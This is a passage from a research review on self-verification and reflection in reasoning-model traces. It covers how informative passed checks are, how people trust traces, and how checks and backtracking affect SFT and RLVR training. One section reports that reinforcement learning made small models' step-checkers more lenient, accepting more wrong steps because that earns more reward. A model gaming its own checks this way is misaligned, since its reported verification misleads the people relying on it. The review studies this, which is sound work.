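Training can improve abstention while shortening traces. Li and Gu trained Qwen3 models to imitate copies of themselves prompted to abstain, using ten updates on a single unanswerable problem. The models then abstained better on seven benchmarks, and their reasoning on unanswerable questions was about half as long. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from rewarding efficiency. In these cases, the removed text probably included much of the reasoning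 that had led the models to answer despite their uncertainty.

But shortening reasoning can also do harm that accuracy scores don't measure. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training models to reason more briefly often made them less safe, more prone to hallucination or less robust across languages. The training changes the model itself, so these losses may not come from missing checks. A version of the training designed to preserve safety shortened traces by 19.3% with much smaller losses.

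### What a passed check tells a reader

Suppose 85% of a model's answers are right, and its check passes 99% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 2,000 answers, the results would be:

| Answer | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right (1,700) | 1,683 | 17 |
| Wrong (300) | 240 | 60 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is right once it has passed:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.99}{0.85 \times 0.99 + 0.15 \times 0.80} = 0.875$$

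Passing the check raises confidence only from 85% to 87.5%. If the check passed just 10% of the wrong answers, a pass would raise it to 98%. Deleting the passed checks from these traces would not change any answers, so accuracy would stay the same. But a reader who takes "I checked this" as near certainty would be wrong about one in eight of the answers that pass. A failed check is far more informative, since 78% of the answers that fail are wrong.

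Real checks can be this lenient. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports how often models accepted their own first solutions on MATH-500. A model based on Llama-3.1-70B accepted all 385 correct solutions, but also 100 of the 115 wrong ones, so passing the check raised the chance that a solution was correct only from 77% to 79.4%. A smaller model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, accepted 266 of 295 correct solutions and 70 of 205 wrong ones. Because its check rejected most of the wrong solutions, passing it raised the chance from 59% to 79%.

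Checks that run code can be more informative, though still far from conclusive. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, agents passed 90% of their correct solutions and detected 61% of the wrong ones. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct, partly because so few were correct to begin with (about 31%, estimated from these averages). When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time.

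Several passed checks are stronger evidence than one only if they can fail independently. In the example with 85% accuracy, four independent passes would raise confidence to 93%. But if all four share a mistake, such as a misread question, the last three add nothing. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that six models' checks were not independent of their errors on questions about medical images. For each model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high if the model had produced that answer itself.

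People's reactions to whole traces are less clear. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and each group below had 25 people.

| What the group saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) |
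|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the trace made people accept more right answers but not more wrong ones. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. However, with only about 100 judgements of each kind per group, chance could explain much of the difference. When participants rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of those they accepted were wrong. The study didn't compare traces with and without their checks, so we can't tell how much of this trust came from the checking.

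## Do verification passages help a model learn even if they change few answers?

A check that leaves an answer unchanged can still be useful if the trace is used for training. In SFT, a model imitates traces that another model wrote, including their checks. In RLVR, a model learns from its own attempts, and its checks affect which attempts end in a correct answer.

For SFT, there is one careful experiment on re-checking an answer the model has already found. The evidence on RLVR is broader, but most of it concerns backtracking while the model is still searching for one.

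### Imitating traces with more checks

Kang and colleagues took mathematics problems from a public collection, with traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. They kept traces that ended correctly and stated the correct answer more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting these traces at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that wrote each trace then wrote the reply after the cut, so no example stopped abruptly.

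Every set contained 28 million tokens. The set cut at the first answer had 6,754 questions with about 4,100 tokens each, and the set cut at the sixth had 3,405 questions with about 8,200 tokens each. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows how much higher the models scored after training on the sixth-answer set than on the first-answer set, averaged over the two models.

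| Source of the training traces | Total gain (points) | From better first answers | From later reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

The gain in first answers can't come from checks that the trained model writes in use, because it writes those after its first answer. With the Qwen3-8B traces, the trained models also needed about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer, whichever set they had learned from. The extra length, 5,636 tokens per trace on average, came almost entirely after that answer, so it could explain only the gain from later reflection.

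Even the training traces cut at the first answer led to correct replies, so the text after that answer almost always confirmed it. Early exit removes such text at inference because it rarely changes an answer, but models trained on more of it solved more problems on the first try.

The experiment doesn't establish that checking itself caused the improvement. The sixth-answer set has twice as much text about each problem, so two separate solutions might have taught the model as much as one solution with five checks. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflection exposes the model to different ways of solving the same problem, but they didn't sort the checks by kind. In the problem about the baker's rolls, the detour through 25 shows a new method but the recomputation doesn't, so they may teach the model different amounts.

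The choice of traces also limits the result. Models tend to restate their answers most often on easy problems, so requiring traces to state the correct answer more than six times probably favoured easy problems. The same amount of checking may be more or less useful in traces on hard problems.

### Do corrections teach more than confirmations?

If checks teach a model to find errors, the best training examples should be traces in which a check finds one. Kang and colleagues tested this on about 6,000 problems, each with two Qwen3-8B traces. One trace contained at least one correction, and in the other every candidate answer was right. They built five training sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the traces contained corrections.

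The share of corrective traces in the training data made no clear difference. Accuracy ranged from 25.6 to 27.3% for the Llama model and from 43.1 to 44.8% for the Qwen model, with no trend in either. The Llama model followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one 5.0% of the time after training with no corrective traces, and 5.3% of the time after training only on corrective traces. For the Qwen model, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%.

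One possible reason is that a corrective trace also contains a mistake, so training on the whole trace teaches the model to write 398 as well as to correct it to 408. Researchers could test this by keeping the mistake in the trace but training only on the text that follows it.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of the noise in such comparisons. If the mix of traces makes no difference, accuracy can vary by 1.7 points between training runs by chance. The gain of about 4 points from more reflection is larger than that, and it appeared with both sources of traces.

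### First answers before and after RLVR

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after RLVR. For MiroMind-M1-RL-7B, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points, and the gain from later reflection rose by 0.1 points. For the 32-billion-parameter version, first-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 points and the gain from reflection by 0.3.

These figures show where accuracy improved, but not why. The attempts contained reflection throughout training, and there was no control without it. Checking can also improve while the gain from reflection stays constant, because there are fewer wrong answers left to correct. For example, if first-answer accuracy rises from 60% to 68% and reflection adds three points both times, reflection reduces errors by 7.5% before training and 9.4% after it.

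Checks could matter more for RLVR than their effect on average accuracy suggests. If every attempt at a question fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. Suppose a model's first answer to a hard question is right 2% of the time, and later checks raise this to 4%. With 16 attempts per question, as in the training of R1-Zero, the chance that at least one succeeds, which lets the model learn from the question, would rise from 28% to 48%.

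However, RLVR doesn't distinguish the useful steps in an attempt from the mistakes. If an attempt first gives 398 and then corrects it to 408, RLVR reinforces the wrong multiplication as strongly as the check that found the error.

### Teaching a model to check before RLVR

RLVR can reinforce only what a model already writes at least occasionally. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a small Qwen2.5 base model reflected in 0.6% of its answers on MATH-500, while a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reflected in almost all of its answers. When they gave the base model the fine-tuned model's reasoning, cut off where a reflection began, the base model reflected 18.6% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore seems to amplify a habit the model already has.

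Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether a model's habit of checking its work affects how much it gains from reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, the Qwen model already checked results and abandoned failing approaches far more often than the Llama model.

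The researchers then *primed* the Llama model, which means they briefly fine-tuned it on examples before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, each set showing particular behaviours. After priming with sets that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Three other conditions help to explain why:

- With empty reasoning in the examples, Llama stayed at roughly 30 to 35%.
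- With meaningless placeholder text as long as the real examples, it stayed in the same range.
- With examples that showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers, it did as well as with correct ones.

Length alone was therefore not enough, and the model didn't need correct solutions to imitate. A further test used two sets of ordinary mathematical writing from the web, each with 8.3 million tokens, one rich in the behaviours and one with little of them. Llama matched Qwen after training on the rich set but improved only a little on the other. This is a better control than placeholder text because both sets contain real mathematics.

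The experiment is weaker evidence about re-checking an answer, because every set of behavioural examples included backtracking and none showed verification alone. Checking is also unusually easy and necessary in Countdown, where the player knows the target and can tell whether the search is over by working out an expression. A model that has reached an answer of 408 rolls has no target to compare it with. Later in training, Qwen largely stopped writing judgements such as "too high" and tried one combination after another, which suggests that continuing the search mattered more than commenting on it.

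### How much backtracking to include

A model can also backtrack too much. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of mistakes and recoveries in the examples that a model imitated before reinforcement learning. They built the examples with search programs for Countdown and Sudoku, and with hand-written rules for Arc-1D, where the model must infer how a row of numbers changes. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, in that order.

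| Task | No recoveries in each example | One | Two (five for Sudoku) | Three (ten for Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 90.1 / 94.1 / 91.5 | 86.9 / 92.1 / 85.3 | 86.1 / 89.3 / 87.2 | 84.8 / 91.4 / 82.6 |
| Countdown | 38.9 / 38.6 / 37.6 | 69.7 / 59.4 / 63.0 | 60.8 / 57.7 / 48.2 | 32.4 / 31.4 / 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 14.4 / 11.8 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 20.8 / 23.4 | 28.9 / 32.1 / 25.2 | 0.0 / 28.0 / 26.9 |

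Examples with no mistakes worked best for Arc-1D, examples with one recovery worked best for Countdown, and examples with five or ten worked best for Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the examples. Two of the Sudoku scores were zero, which shows that training can fail completely, so small differences in that row mean little.

Training on flawless solutions before reinforcement learning may even hurt a model's performance. Reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-3B to 47.9% on Countdown without any priming, but only to 38.9% when the model had first imitated flawless solutions. Imitating them may have made the model less likely to develop trial and error.

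Part of the benefit comes from the model searching longer when it answers. On Countdown, the published counts suggest that the 3-billion-parameter model wrote about 109 tokens per answer after training on flawless examples and 796 after training on examples with one recovery. But length can't explain the whole benefit, because the model wrote nearly as much, 745 tokens, after training on examples with three recoveries, and was less than half as accurate as it was with one.

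The backtracking also has to relate to the question. When Cai and colleagues paired each question with a trace from a different question, the later reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing, even though the traces contained all the usual phrases. Traces that addressed the right question but reached a wrong answer still helped on some tasks.

A small test on ordinary mathematics had a similar result. A stronger model rewrote textbook solutions so that each included a mistake and a recovery, and a model with half a billion parameters trained on these solutions scored 25.7% instead of 20.8%. This result is harder to interpret because the rewriting may have made the solutions easier to learn from in other ways.

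The models in these experiments still backtrack at inference, and neither Cai and colleagues nor Gandhi and colleagues measured first-attempt accuracy separately. Hu and colleagues discuss both studies alongside the one by Kang and colleagues, and conclude that reflection in the training data is crucial for first-attempt accuracy and for learning to search. Only the SFT experiment supports the claim about first-attempt accuracy.

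### Why dead ends can be instructive

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) analyzes mathematically what a model can learn from its own failures. It represents reasoning as a walk through a network. The walk starts at a fork with $W$ branches, only one of which leads to the target. Each branch is a chain of $K$ links, and each link consists of $L$ parallel paths.

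In this network, retreating from a wrong branch is difficult. After stepping back across a link, the model has one path that leads on towards the fork and $L$ that lead back into the dead end. A model that chooses at random will usually turn around. SFT on the shortest solutions doesn't help, because those examples never enter a wrong branch, and so training never changes how the model behaves there. RLVR does help, because the model enters wrong branches in its own attempts. The expected number of steps to reach the target grows in proportion to

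$$W L^K \;\text{ after SFT,} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W K \;\text{ after RLVR.}$$

For $L = 5$ and $K = 10$, $L^K$ is almost 10 million, about a million times $K$. Wei and Kim also prove that a model can learn the skill through SFT on the RLVR model's traces. Imitation therefore works in this setting, as long as the examples include retreats.

The proof supports backtracking but not confirmatory checks. Each training attempt ends as soon as it reaches the target, so the model never writes anything after a correct answer. The reward also includes a length penalty, which favours models that backtrack quickly.

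### Learning to judge each step

Learning to check its work could make a model better at solving problems, even if it doesn't check when solving them. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with very small models of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. The models learned multiplication and Sudoku as sequences of symbols, without natural language.

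Each model first learned to imitate correct solution steps. Some then trained further on both the original examples and a new task, labelling steps as right or wrong. A program supplied the correct labels. The researchers tested the models with checking switched off, so any improvement had to come from better first attempts.

Learning to give one label per step considerably improved the two smaller models, but not the largest, on multiplication problems like those in training. More detailed labels, which marked each part of a step, helped the largest model, but not the smallest, on problems with more digits than those in training. Yu and colleagues suggest that judging steps forces a model to represent them better internally, as long as the judging isn't too hard for it.

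This is direct evidence that learning to check can improve work done without checks. But the labels also showed the models which of their own steps were wrong, which the original examples didn't. A reasoning model that writes "Yes, 408" has no outside labels to rely on, and its verdict may be mistaken.

Reinforcement learning didn't make the small models better judges. They rejected fewer correct steps afterwards, but they also accepted more wrong ones. In the simplified theory that accompanies the experiments, let $\mu$ be the chance that a proposed step is correct, $e_-$ the chance of rejecting a correct step, and $e_+$ the chance of accepting a wrong one. The share of accepted steps that are correct is

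$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}$$

and the expected number of proposals for a solution of $n$ steps is $n$ divided by the denominator. Take ten steps and $\mu = 0.8$. With $e_- = 0.3$ and $e_+ = 0.1$, a solution takes about 17 proposals and is right 70% of the time. With the two error rates swapped, it takes about 13 proposals and is right 45% of the time. When attempts have a length limit, the more lenient judge can finish more of them and so collect more reward, which Yu and colleagues offer as the reason for the shift. RLVR can thus increase the amount of checking, or keep it in place, without making the checks more accurate.

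### Reflecting in training but not in use

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* is designed to use reflection as a training aid and then do without it. In this method, by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, training on a task works as follows:

1. The model makes an attempt and receives feedback and a reward from the environment.
2. If the attempt did poorly, the model writes a reflection on what to change.
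3. It makes a second attempt with the reflection in view.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and on the reflection, which receives the second attempt's reward.
5. The model also learns by SFT to produce successful second attempts from the original task alone.

In use, the model makes a single attempt without feedback or reflection. The researchers compared the new method with ordinary RLVR on two grid puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban, whose rules the model had to discover, and on HotpotQA, where it searched for facts. RLVR got ten attempts per task, while the new method got five first attempts and five second ones. In another version, the model saw its first attempt and a general request to improve, but wrote no reflection. The table shows final rewards for Qwen3-4B and Olmo-3-7B, where 1 is the maximum.

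| Task | RLVR | With reflection | Second attempt but no reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.86 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.56 / 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| Sokoban | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.06 |

Written reflection helped in all six cases. It accounts for only part of the largest gain, Qwen3-4B's on Sokoban, because second attempts without reflection already raised the score from 0.06 to 0.59. On FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B did worse than under RLVR unless it wrote reflections.

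So reflection can improve a model that no longer reflects when it is used. But in this experiment, the model reflects after outside feedback shows what happened and that its first attempt did poorly. The checks in a reasoning trace come before any such feedback, and most follow an answer that was already right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can learn from reflecting on known failures, but weak evidence that they learn from confirmatory checks.

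### RLVR with the thinking block switched off

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners*, found that RLVR without a thinking block produced better reasoning models, which suggests that checks in the thinking block aren't essential for learning. They gave models that already produced long traces an empty thinking block throughout training, so all the working had to go in the reply. The token limit rose in three stages, from 2,000 to 8,000 for the R1-Distill models and from 4,000 to 16,000 for the Qwen3 models.

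They then tested the models with thinking switched back on. The control was ordinary RLVR with the same total compute. Each cell gives the average score over six benchmarks, then the AIME 2025 score, both in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | RLVR with an empty block |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.0 / 23.0 | 25.3 / 27.1 | 29.2 / 30.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.2 / 40.0 | 43.0 / 40.4 | 47.8 / 44.6 |
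| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 / 68.3 | 60.2 / 67.0 | 63.8 / 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8 / 73.2 | 66.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 76.0 |

The advantage remained when ordinary RLVR followed. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.7% with both stages, compared with 62.0% when the same compute went entirely to ordinary RLVR. The traces also became shorter. Qwen3-14B averaged 14,100 tokens with thinking on, down from 17,100 before training, whereas ordinary RLVR raised the average to 18,500.

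Much of this is probably because each attempt took less compute. With an empty block, the models' outputs were at first more than 70% shorter, so the same compute allowed more attempts. These shorter outputs also suited the short token limits. When Xu and colleagues applied the same limits to ordinary RLVR on Qwen3-4B, its average fell to 52.9%, presumably because the limits cut off many traces before they reached an answer.

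As with NoThinking, the model can still check its work in the reply. Xu and colleagues measured verification as a share of all steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share fell quickly in the first stage, grew in the second and rose sharply in the third, as the limit loosened. They saw a similar pattern when they tested the model with thinking on, and they suggest that the model carried over checking habits it had learned in its replies. If so, the method trains a model to check its work in the reply instead of in its thinking.

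The first stage is the best evidence against the need for checks, since the model improved while its share of verification fell. Its average with thinking on rose from 22.0% to 26.7%. But almost half of that increase came from GPQA-Diamond, where its score rose from 16.3% to 29.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the original model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and part of the gain may come from learning to finish its answers. On the two AIME exams, which are less open to this objection, it gained 2.5 and 3.9 points.

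### Which explanation fits which result

Four explanations could account for the benefits of reflection in training. They lead to different predictions, and some apply to only one kind of training.

| Explanation | Best evidence | A test that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Checks show several ways to solve a problem | Better first answers after SFT on longer traces | Train on checks that use a new method, and separately on ones that repeat the old method |
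| Longer traces give more text about each problem | The set cut at the sixth answer had twice as much text per question | Replace the checks with a second, independent solution of the same length |
| Backtracking finds more correct answers to reinforce | Countdown and Sudoku after priming | Count how many questions have at least one correct attempt during RLVR, with and without backtracking |
| Judging work improves the model's grasp of each step | Small models that solved more problems with checking switched off | Train on checks with accurate verdicts, and separately on checks with random ones |

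Exploration can't explain the SFT result, because a model in SFT makes no attempts of its own. The main remaining explanations are that the model benefits from seeing varied methods or from training on more text. It may also learn to judge steps better, but that fits poorly with the finding that corrective traces were no more useful than confirmatory ones.

Exploration is the most natural explanation for Countdown and Sudoku. If it is correct, backtracking should help most where a direct attempt usually fails, and the results of Cai and colleagues broadly follow that pattern. Confirming an answer that is already right should help little, since the attempt would have earned its reward anyway. The results with length penalties fit this second prediction, although those models still wrote some re-checks, which may have been the useful ones.

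The clearest test for RLVR would be to train two copies of one model, letting one write full traces and ending the other's attempts at the first candidate answer. Researchers would have to give both copies the same number of updates and prevent the second from checking in its reply. After training, both would write full traces on new questions. If the second copy's first answers were less accurate, that would mean the checks had helped the model learn to solve problems. If only its final answers were less accurate, the checks would mainly have taught the model to check.
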